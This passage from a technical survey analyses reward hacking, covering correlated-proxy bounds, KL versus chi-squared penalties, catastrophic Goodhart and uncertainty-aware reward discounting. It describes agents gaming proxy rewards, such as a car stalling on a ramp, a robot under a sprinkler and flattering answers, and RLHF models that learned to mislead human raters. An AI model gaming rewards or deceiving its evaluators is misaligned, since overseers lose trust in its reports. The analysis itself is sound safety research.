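In the last example, B was an assumption that the familiar data could not correct. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the correlation between the learned reward and the true objective on familiar outputs, which a developer can estimate. It combines this correlation with a measure of how far the policy has moved to get a lower bound on the improvement in the true objective. These two quantities correspond roughly to proxy error and distribution-shift error, and a developer can measure each without the other. But the resulting discount is the product of the two quantities, so it does not split into a separate margin for each error.

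### Which rewards count as proxies

A definition of reward hacking should leave out rewards that nobody had reason to choose. Optimising −u would lower the true value u, but −u was never a plausible proxy for it. Earlier definitions were too strict. Under one, a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward. Another assumes that the two rewards differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere, which is false in many realistic cases.

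Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually have an ordinary range of behaviour in mind and choose a reward that fits it. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. They therefore count r̂ as a proxy for u if the two have a positive correlation ρ (written r in the paper) over the outputs of a base policy. The base policy is π_ref here, and its outputs form the reference distribution μ. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

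The definition lets the proxy and the true objective disagree by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. When the researchers trained simulated cars to maximise average speed, a car stopped permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow for merging cars, so average speed rose, but the commutes of drivers stuck on the ramp grew indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the researchers could not have predicted it from the correlation under ordinary driving.

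### Deriving the bound

The derivation first puts both rewards on a common scale. Subtract each one's average under μ and divide by its standard deviation there:

ẑ = (r̂ − E_μ(r̂)) / σ_r̂ and z = (u − E_μ(u)) / σ_u

Under μ, ẑ and z now both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of ẑ · z is ρ. Let ĝ be the average of ẑ under the new policy and g the average of z under the same policy. These are the gains in learned reward and in true value, measured in standard deviations over the base policy's outputs. A developer can observe ĝ and wants to know g.

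Next, split the learned reward into a part that follows the true objective and a remainder:

ẑ = ρz + e

Under μ, the remainder e averages zero and is uncorrelated with z. Its variance is 1 − ρ², because ρz accounts for ρ² of the total variance of 1. Averaging over outputs from π gives ĝ = ρg + E_π(e), and therefore

g = (ĝ − E_π(e)) / ρ

The true gain falls short of ĝ/ρ only if the new policy favours outputs with a positive remainder, and its power to do so depends on how much it has changed. Since e averages zero under μ, summing over all outputs gives

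E_π(e) = Σ (π − μ) · e = Σ (√μ · e) · ((π − μ) / √μ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. One of these sums is the variance of e, which is 1 − ρ². The other is the chi-squared divergence between the policies:

χ² = Σ (π − μ)² / μ

Substituting both gives the theorem in the paper:

g ≥ (1/ρ) · (ĝ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

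The chi-squared divergence is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient minus 1. It equals 1 for a policy that samples only from the better half of the base policy's outputs, 4 for one that samples only from the best fifth, and about 31 for best-of-64 sampling. If π can produce an output that the base policy never produces, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Suppose the learned reward has risen by one standard deviation, so ĝ = 1. The guaranteed true gain is then:

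| | χ² = 1 | χ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| ρ = 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

A worse proxy cannot give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/ρ. Applying the same inequality to ẑ instead of e gives ĝ ≤ √χ². The guaranteed gain is therefore at most √χ² · (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, and this limit falls as ρ falls.

In the column for χ² = 1, a learned gain of 1 is the largest that any policy could achieve. Reaching it would require the policy to raise each output's probability exactly in proportion to ẑ. The true gain would then be exactly ρ, or 0.9, not 0.63. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* removes this slack by working out the exact worst case over every true reward with the given correlation:

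g ≥ ρĝ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − ĝ²)

This is because ĝ² of the total movement χ² goes towards higher learned reward, and only the rest can go towards errors that are not visible in the learned reward. At ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 4, the bound improves only from 0.142 to 0.145. Both bounds reach zero at the same distance, χ² = ĝ²/(1 − ρ²), so they guarantee a gain in exactly the same cases. For ĝ = 1, that distance is 5.3 when ρ = 0.9 and 50 when ρ = 0.99.

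These distances are short for reward optimisation. If the learned reward is normally distributed, best-of-64 sampling raises it by about 2.3 standard deviations, with a χ² of 31. The theorem would then guarantee an improvement only if the correlation exceeded 0.91.

### One discount from two measurements

Before the division by ρ, the discount is √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces it by 0.59 when χ² = 4 but by only 0.29 when χ² = 1. A developer cannot ask how much margin an imperfect proxy needs without also saying how far the policy will move. A fixed margin for each error would be too large for some combinations and too small for others. (The next section takes up the rules for adding margins.)

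The quantity 1 − ρ² also differs from proxy error, because it combines the raters' and the reward model's mistakes on the reference data and leaves out any mistake that only shifts or rescales all the values. The correlation does not change if raters overvalue every answer by 0.3, or if r̂ exaggerates every difference in value by the same factor.

In effect, the theorem bounds shift error, which equals σ_r̂ · ĝ − σ_u · g. If both standard deviations are 1, the guaranteed gain of 0.14 in the table means shift error is at most 0.86. Like Wahi's bound, the theorem does not cover the average gap under μ.

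The chatbot example shows how the two measurements can fail together. Almost all of the base policy's answers are plain or flattering, and both r̂ and u score the plain ones higher. A developer who computed ρ from a sample with only these two kinds of answer would therefore get exactly 1 and apply no discount, even though r̂ overrates flattery by 0.6. Training raised the learned reward from 0.96 to 1.12, which is two standard deviations, so the theorem would appear to guarantee a true gain of two standard deviations, but the true value fell by 1.75.

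The theorem's bound holds when it is calculated with the true correlation. If the base policy gives the strange answer once in a million times, the true correlation ρ is about 0.99996. Training raised that answer's probability to 0.4, so χ² is about 160,000. The discount is then 0.0094 × 400 = 3.75, and the lower bound is 2 − 3.75 = −1.75, which equals the actual result. But a sample of 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of containing the strange one. The further a policy moves from the base policy, the more precisely the developer has to know ρ, which depends on rare outputs that a sample is likely to miss.

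### What to measure the correlation against

Someone has to judge u for a sample of the base policy's outputs, but not for the new policy's outputs, which is an advantage over measuring the error after training. The sample can also be small enough for experts to spend time on each output.

The sample of expert judgements cannot be very small. If the scores are roughly normal and 100 judgements give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. At the lower end, the bound does not guarantee any true gain for a learned gain of 1 with χ² = 4. With 1,000 judgements, the lower end rises to about 0.89, and the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.09. Random mistakes by the experts lower the measured correlation and so make the bound more cautious, but a bias they share with the reward model raises it and makes the bound unsafe.

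Using the original feedback, r_h, in place of expert judgement is the extreme case of a shared bias. Suppose the reward model's correlation with the raters is 0.95 and the raters' correlation with the truth is 0.9. If the reward model's own mistakes are unrelated to the truth, its correlation with the truth is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Without that assumption, it could be from 0.72 to 0.99. For ĝ = 1 and χ² = 4, a developer who used 0.95 would report a guaranteed gain of 0.40, but at 0.855 the bound doesn't guarantee any gain.

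As with PET's guarantee, the theorem remains valid with r_h in place of u, but then guarantees an improvement only as the raters judge it. The same limit applies to a lemma that Laidlaw and colleagues use to argue that learned rewards are correlated proxies. If the mean squared difference between r̂ and u under μ is at most a fraction ε of u's variance, then ρ is at least 1 − ε. The condition also implies the stronger bound ρ ≥ √(1 − ε), so an error of 10% gives a correlation of at least about 0.95. But validation compares r̂ with the labels, so a low validation error establishes a high correlation only with r_h.

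### Which distance to penalise

The theorem suggests training the policy to maximise

E_π(r̂) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_r̂ · √(1 − ρ²)

This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. The first is that it uses the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio, while KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. If training raises the strange answer's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but χ² is 100.

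The other change matters only for systems that act over many steps. For these, μ and π are distributions over the states an agent visits and the actions it takes there. A penalty on actions compares what the two policies would do in the same state, and small differences can add up over many steps. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of permanently leaving a good state, and training raises this to 2%. The daily KL divergence is only 0.004, but the chance that the agent is still in the good state after 100 days drops from 37% to 13%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, for any correlation below 1 and a very broad class of penalties on actions alone, there is some environment in which the penalised score rises while the true value falls, so these penalties cannot guarantee an improvement.

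They tested the alternatives in five environments. In the traffic simulator described above, the true reward depends on commute times. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the lockdown level, and the proxy omits the political cost. In a type 1 diabetes simulator, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand under a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The fifth environment is a chatbot, where the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters and the true objective is one with 8 billion.

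The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Penalty on | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
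| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Nothing | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| *Base policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than the base policy. Whether the penalty covered changes in states usually mattered more than which divergence it used. In the diabetes simulator, penalising only changes in actions did not improve on the base policy, because doses only slightly smaller than usual carried the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in both states and actions with χ² achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best method achieved only about 21% of the corresponding improvement.

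The advantage of χ² over KL was less consistent. When the penalty covered both states and actions, χ² did better in all four simulators, but by a large margin only in the tomato simulator. When the penalty covered states alone, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic simulators, although KL's traffic results varied enormously between runs.

A chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt does not influence which prompts it receives, so a penalty on its answers already covers the whole distribution. In this setting, the main benefit of χ² was reliability. χ² beat the base policy at tested strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. At the best strength for each penalty, a language model judge preferred the χ² policies to the base policy in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The range for KL was 12% to 54% because one of the five runs collapsed. Laidlaw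 and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter for language models too, once developers train them on long conversations and tool use.

These experiments support the shape of the penalty more than its size. The researchers tried a range of values for λ and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe, instead of setting λ from a measured correlation. In each of the four simulators, the best χ² penalty had a λ of one fifth of σ_r̂, the value the theorem gives for a correlation of 0.98.

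*Robust Optimization* avoids using the true reward to tune its method, but it too searches over values of ρ. For the same environments, it chose the values that gave the best worst-case return, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes, and it acknowledges that no principled way to choose ρ exists. It also found that policies trained with the original method still reached states that the base policy never visits, where the theorem gives no guarantee. That method estimates the ratio of π to μ with a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. This network had received too little training, and training it for longer reduced the problem. The paper still excludes trajectories that reach unvisited states from its reported worst-case returns, because the worst case there has no lower limit, and lists their frequency separately.

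### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a more basic reason to distrust KL. It writes the learned reward as r̂ = u + X, where X is the error, and considers the case where X has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large errors are then rare, but not rare enough for KL to control.

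Their central theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However high a target average someone names, and however small a KL divergence, another distribution exists that exceeds the target while staying within that divergence. The proof raises the probability of exceeding a threshold t to c/t and leaves the distribution otherwise in proportion. This adds at least about c to the average, because it moves a share c/t of the outputs to values above t. If F(t) was the original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is approximately

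(c/t) · log(c / (t · F(t)))

For a heavy tail, −log F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression goes to zero as t increases. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and c = 10.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

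Both changes raise the average error by more than 10. For the more extreme one, a KL penalty is close to zero, but a χ² penalty is prohibitively large. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−x) of an error above x, the change at t = 1,000 would have a KL divergence of about 10, and raising the threshold would not reduce it.

Kwa and colleagues then prove that the result also holds for language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true value u is light-tailed, its average approaches the base policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero, so all the apparent improvement is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the true value ends up no worse than it began. If u is also heavy-tailed, its average could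 fall without limit.

Such a policy would be hard to recognise from its outputs, because it matches the base policy nearly all the time and only rarely takes an action with an enormous reward. A reader of the companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that those outputs would first have to turn up in training, where their rewards would stand out. The post now calls detection "difficult" instead of "impossible". The remaining concern is a system that can work out which actions would score enormously without trying them, like the planner at the end of the previous section.

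The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow, in which case u could grow too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a target. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. To raise the reward without raising the divergence, it can exploit larger errors and offset the extra divergence by giving worse ordinary answers or exploiting errors less often. Once nearly all of the reward comes from errors, giving worse ordinary answers lowers the reward less.

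The companion post suggests two remedies. One is to bound the reward, which removes the tail but can introduce proxy error. A trading system with a bounded reward, for instance, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The other is to cap how much more likely the policy can make any action than a base policy does. A quantilizer does this by sampling at random from the top fraction of the base policy's actions. If no action becomes more than k times as likely, χ² is at most k − 1, so the cap also limits the distance used in the correlated-proxies theorem. However, that theorem requires r̂ and u to have finite variances. Some distributions that analysts fit to financial returns have infinite variance, and ρ is undefined for a reward with such a distribution.

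### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, which implies light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens also had light tails.

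Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but Llama's probability of producing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.4. Selecting the top one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs would raise the reward far more at about the same divergence.

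This is reasonable evidence that these two models did not have the heavy tails that the theorem requires. But it concerns only the tail of r̂, and a light-tailed r̂ could in principle result from heavy tails in u and X that cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. They could also search only a tiny part of the possible texts. The companion post predicts heavier tails where rewards depend on events in the world. Agents in simulated physics have found exploits that scored thousands of times higher than normal, and an evaluator that writes its ratings on an unbounded scale might be manipulated into writing an enormous number.

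### Are error and value independent?

When both u and X have light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove a reassuring result. As β approaches zero, the average true value under the best policy grows without limit, provided that u itself has no upper limit and is independent of the error. The exponential form of the optimised policy shows why. Its weight on an output is

exp((u + X)/β) = exp(u/β) · exp(X/β)

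If u and X are independent under the base policy and both factors have finite averages, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of u. The policy improves u exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward and the same β, even though the error raises the learned reward.

Assuming independence gives a much stronger guarantee than knowing only the correlation. Suppose u and X are independent and normal with equal variances, so ρ is 0.71. True value then rises by 0.71 standard deviations for every standard deviation of learned reward, however far training goes. The correlated-proxies theorem, which doesn't assume independence, guarantees no improvement for the same policy once learned reward has risen by 1.12 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of about 0.6.

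Critics have objected that real misspecification does not look like noise added to the truth. One can always define X as r̂ − u, but that does not make X a separate quantity with its own distribution. If r̂ and u are unrelated functions, X depends on both by construction. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of mannequins. An expert who judges plans well may judge them badly when they contain skilled manipulation. In such cases the relation between r̂ and u changes, as in extremal Goodhart.

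One defence of an additive error is that it has a natural meaning in at least two situations: when the reward omits something that people value, and when it includes something they do not, such as success at fooling the overseer. A reward trained to approximate u should also share real features with it, so their correlation on familiar outputs is no coincidence. These are fair reasons to add an error term, but not to assume independence. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and in the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one of them calls it "required and pretty unrealistic".

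The objection therefore weakens the reassuring theorem and leaves the alarming one intact, since the proof for heavy tails does not use independence. Nor is there an obvious weaker condition that would save the reassurance. Kwa and colleagues consider a u that is normal with variance 1 and a policy that keeps only outputs scoring above some threshold. If every output has independent normal error with variance 4, raising the threshold increases the average u without limit. Now remove the error from every output whose u is above 1 or below −1. The reward has become more accurate and is still unbiased at every value of u, but the highest scores now belong almost entirely to mediocre outputs with large errors. However high the threshold, the average u never exceeds about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because among the outputs that still have errors, those with higher u pass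 the threshold more easily.)

Training runs also provide evidence against independence. Light tails and independence together would rule out overoptimisation, but overoptimisation appears repeatedly in experiments on language models, including those that use ensembles. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, though better searches might still find heavy tails. In the chatbot's three answers, too, the true value falls as the error rises.

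## Uncertainty-aware reward discounting: two discounts in one formula

The correlated-proxies bound requires someone to judge the true value of a sample of outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead uses two kinds of disagreement, which are easier to measure. Five estimators each predict how much reward an action will eventually bring, and three annotators each rate its immediate reward. The more either group disagrees about an action, the more the method discounts it.

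### How the two discounts interact

If V is the average of the estimators' predictions, an action's score is

score = V / (1 + λ · (w_m · σ_m + w_h · σ_h))

Here σ_m is the standard deviation of the estimators' predictions and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. λ sets the overall severity of the discount, and w_m and w_h weight the two sources of uncertainty. Apart from occasional random exploration, the system takes the action with the highest score.

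Suppose V = 10, λ = 2 and both weights are 0.5. If both standard deviations are zero, the action scores 10. If one is 1 and the other is zero, it scores 10/2 = 5. If both are 1, it scores 10/3 = 3.33. Whichever source of disagreement is counted first removes 5 points, and the other removes only 1.67 more. Two separate factors of one half would leave 2.5, and two separate subtractions of 5 would leave 0. If the estimators' standard deviation is 2 and the annotators' is zero, the score is also 3.33, because the formula applies a single discount based on the weighted total.

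Because the formula divides instead of subtracting, a positive value stays positive however large the disagreement. With both standard deviations at 100, an action with V = 10 still scores 0.05, higher than a safe action worth zero. Disagreement also makes bad actions look better. An action with V = −10 scores −10 if everyone agrees, but −3.33 if both standard deviations are 1. Singha's proof that the score cannot be negative applies only when V is not negative.

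The choice of zero point also affects which action wins. The uncertain action worth 10 scores 3.33 and loses to a certain action worth 4. Subtracting 2 from every value makes the uncertain action win, 2.67 to 2. A developer who applied the formula to an ordinary reward model would therefore have to choose a zero point first, as with worst-case planning.

Singha motivates the formula with a standard expression for risk-averse choice, V − κU²/2, where U is the total uncertainty and κ is the aversion to risk. Dividing by V gives the factor 1 − z, with z = κU²/(2V). This factor is negative when uncertainty is large, so Singha replaces it with 1/(1 + z), which is nearly the same when z is small. The final formula replaces z with λU. This drops the square and the division by V, so the theory of risk aversion no longer determines the size of the discount.

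### A convergence proof for a fixed discount

The estimators learn by repeatedly moving the value of an action towards its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available afterwards, where γ is slightly below 1. Singha proves that these updates converge to a single set of values even when a discount multiplies the reward. The proof compares any two sets of estimates. The discounted reward is the same for both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and each update shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size.

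The reward cancels only if the discount is the same for both sets of estimates, but σ_m depends on the estimates. Suppose two estimators both value an action at 3 in one run, but value it at 2.29 and 3.71 in another, a standard deviation of 1. No estimate differs by more than 0.71 between the runs. At the settings above, an immediate reward of 4 counts as 4 in the first run and 2 in the second, so the updates can move the two runs' estimates further apart.

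Training may still settle, because estimators that learn from the same rewards tend to agree eventually, but their part of the discount then disappears. Singha reports this pattern, with σ_m falling as the agent gained experience while σ_h stayed high where the reward was deceptive. The theorem's rule also differs from the one above, because it discounts only the immediate reward, while the score divides the whole of V.

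### Traps on a grid

In Singha's main experiments, an agent starts in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and has 40 moves to reach a goal worth 10. Each ordinary move subtracts 0.1. One square is a trap, which adds 4 to the reward the agent sees but lowers a hidden true reward. Entering the trap does not end the episode, so the agent can step off and on again. The trap is six moves from the start, which leaves time for 18 visits.

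| What reduces the score | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 |
| Estimator disagreement only | 4 |
| Annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Both | 0 |

Calculating both disagreements without using them to discount anything still left 13.5 visits, so the improvement came from the discount.

Singha programmed the annotators to disagree at the trap. In the main text, one annotator rates the trap correctly, one consistently finds it mildly attractive, and one gives it wildly varying ratings. In an appendix, all three instead report the true reward plus random noise, with much more noise at the trap for the third annotator. Those ratings are right on average, so an agent that learned from the average rating would have no reason to enter the trap. In both versions, disagreement peaks exactly where the reward is wrong. If all three annotators had found the trap equally attractive, σ_h would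 have been zero there.

Singha also added random noise of up to 30% to the ratings. Safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 for the baseline and only from 0.3 to 0.4 for the full method. But random noise increases the discount by making annotators disagree more, which a consistent mistake would not do.

The ablation does not show that the two sources need separate discounts either. Both weights stayed at 0.5 throughout the experiments. If removing one source left the other's weight unchanged, it also weakened the total discount, so the four visits might have happened because the discount was too weak rather than because one kind of information was missing. Running each source alone at a higher λ would distinguish these explanations. Singha varied λ for the full method and found that values below 2 allowed some exploitation, while values above 10 made the agent reluctant to explore.

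The agent must also reach the goal, not just avoid the trap. The full method's true return was −4.0, which equals the total for 40 moves at −0.1 each if the agent never reached the goal. Its observed return was 9.1, the return for taking the shortest route to a goal in the opposite corner. The true and observed returns should be about the same for an agent that avoids the trap, but these differ by 13.1, and Singha gives the gap as 3.2.

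One possible explanation is that the agent hovered near the trap. The squares around it have high value because they lead back to it, but the annotators disagree only about the trap itself. Dividing V by the disagreement would make entering the trap unattractive but leave the neighbouring squares attractive. The rule in the convergence theorem would probably have failed differently. Singha reports a σ_h of about 1.25 at the trap, which reduces its reward from 4 to 1.8 once the estimators agree. Eighteen visits would still give a total reward of about 30 after subtracting the penalties for the other moves, far more than going to the goal.

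### The larger grid and the walking robots

On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard deep Q-network made 4,289.5 trap visits over the last 100 episodes. Singha's method made 274, a reduction of 93.6%. Three other methods, which penalise unfamiliar actions or limit how fast the policy changes, made between 4,301 and 4,367. Their failure makes sense because the traps are a proxy error in states the agent visits constantly, so caution about novelty does not help.

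The average rewards in the same comparison suggest that no agent reached the goal under any of the five methods. For every method, the average reward equals 4.1 times the number of trap visits per episode, minus 10, to two decimal places. An agent would get this total over 100 moves if each trap visit earned 4, every other move lost 0.1 and it never reached the goal. For Singha's method, 4.1 × 2.74 − 10 gives the reported 1.23. Singha attributes this low reward to avoiding the traps, but going straight to the goal would have earned 8.3. The paper also gives the limit as 80 moves, and another table reports 10 visits against 141 for a grid of the same size with the same number of traps. The large reduction in visits is therefore weak evidence that the method produces useful behaviour.

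The walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, are simulated and earn reward for moving forward. On Walker2d, agents trained with two standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, while Singha's agent stayed near 110. Singha treats 110 as the aligned level and attributes the higher returns to agents exploiting the simulator by vibrating their joints or leaning. The aligned level comes from a separate policy that was trained with a penalty on joint acceleration and had an average return of 108.3 over 20 runs.

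This makes a low score a success by definition. An agent that had simply learned less would also score near 110, and the comparison does not include a measured true reward that would distinguish the two cases. Ordinary agents usually reach returns in the thousands on Walker2d after a million training steps, the number used here, so a return of 350 could just mean the agent walks poorly.

### Wrong answers that raters agree on

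Singha calls σ_m epistemic uncertainty and σ_h, the disagreement among annotators, aleatoric uncertainty. Like any ensemble's disagreement, σ_m is an imperfect measure of shift error because it misses mistakes that come from the raters or that all the estimators share. Annotator disagreement is an even weaker measure of proxy error, because raters can agree on a bad answer and disagree about a good one.

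For example, a flattering answer might be worth 0.2 but get 0.8 from every rater. A useful answer might be worth 0.9 but get 1.1 from some raters and 0.7 from others because they disagree about its length. Without a discount, the useful answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8. With λ = 2 and w_h = 0.5, the standard deviation of 0.2 in its ratings reduces its score to 0.75, while the flattering answer stays at 0.8, so the discount makes the system choose the worse answer.

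Disagreements like this are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets where several people compared the same pairs of answers. Raters diverged on more than 30% of the pairs, and over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. In one pair, the answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Factual mistakes and other errors played a part in only 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. A discount based on σ_h would mostly have penalised answers because raters' tastes differed.

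Agreement on wrong answers is harder to study because researchers need to know the right ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers whose correctness the researchers could check. After RLHF, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing but no better at the tasks. This increase in rater error is the overlap between proxy error and shift error, and if all the raters were convinced, they would show no disagreement.

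AI models that serve as raters also share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The effective number of independent judges among k is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · corr)

where corr is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For those nine judges it was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. However many judges a developer adds, the effective number cannot exceed 1/corr, or 2.6 and 4.8 for these two panels.

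Working conditions might produce a shared bias among human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could lead raters to prefer a different kind of answer. If their judgements all shifted in the same direction, averaging them would not remove the bias, and checking whether raters agree would not reveal it. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

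### Different uncertainties, different responses

Even the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can fail in practice. The usual method estimates both from one ensemble of classifiers, counting the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions as aleatoric and the additional uncertainty from their disagreement as epistemic. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, cites an image classification experiment in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated.

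Part of this is arithmetic, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose five models each choose between two labels with complete certainty. They can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so epistemic uncertainty can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67 (in natural-log units). For any value in between, at least one model must be less than certain, and its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Larger models are usually more confident, which moves their predictions into the region where the two estimates depend on each other. In the experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell to about 20% of the total for the largest models.

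It works better to take the estimates from separate sources, as Singha's method does. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) takes one estimate from disagreement among five parts of a model and the other from a separate output trained to predict disagreement among people. On restaurant reviews, the separate output had a correlation of 0.79 with actual human disagreement, compared with 0.36 when the five parts were used without it.

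| | People expected to agree | People expected to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Model's parts agree | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| Model's parts disagree | 56.6% | 65.3% |

The table shows how often the model's prediction matched the human label. The model was most accurate where it predicted that people would disagree but its parts agreed, so a discount for predicted human disagreement would have applied to its most accurate predictions. Mukherjee and colleagues instead recommend collecting more data where the model's parts disagree and having a person review cases where people are likely to disagree.

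*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies a similar idea to RLHF. The system generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the answer it scores highest. Prompts with a split vote go to an oracle, a trusted source of preference labels, and the ensemble labels the rest. The system also drops pairs of answers when the reward models' preference probabilities are close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%. With the same number of oracle labels, this method produced better policies than three alternatives. But if all the reward models make the same mistake about a prompt, the vote is unanimous and the system never sends that prompt to the oracle.

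σ_h is also difficult to use with ordinary preference data, because most raters only choose between two answers, whereas Singha's annotators give numerical ratings. If one answer leads by 1 point on average and the difference in ratings has a standard deviation of 2, about 69% of raters will prefer it. A lead of 2 points with a standard deviation of 4 gives the same percentage. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that the variance in a Gaussian reward model cannot be identified from such choices alone, and uses two additional reference points, or anchors, to make it identifiable.

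### Rules for combining margins

If each margin is a worst-case limit, a developer should add them. An error of at most 3 and another of at most 4 cannot total more than 7, however they are related. If the margins are standard deviations a and b, the rule depends on the correlation between the errors:

combined standard deviation = √(a² + b² + 2 · corr · a · b)

With a = 3 and b = 4, the result is 5 at zero correlation, about 6.1 at a correlation of 0.5, and 7 at a correlation of 1. The correlated-proxies discount follows neither rule because it multiplies its two measurements.

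The formula comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008), a standard reference for laboratories. The Guide illustrates it with ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. If the standard is off, all ten are off in the same direction, so the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms.

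Singha's formula adds the weighted standard deviations, as if the errors were perfectly correlated. Treating the errors as independent would replace the total of 2 in the opening example with √2 and raise the score from 3.33 to 4.14. Neither choice is well justified without an estimate of the correlation.

The Guide multiplies a combined standard deviation by a factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get a margin. If errors are roughly normal, a factor of 2 covers about 95% of cases. Independent standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5, which gives a margin of 10, whereas adding two separate 95% margins would give 6 + 8 = 14. However, a factor chosen for ordinary measurements may be too small for a learned reward because of the optimizer's curse.

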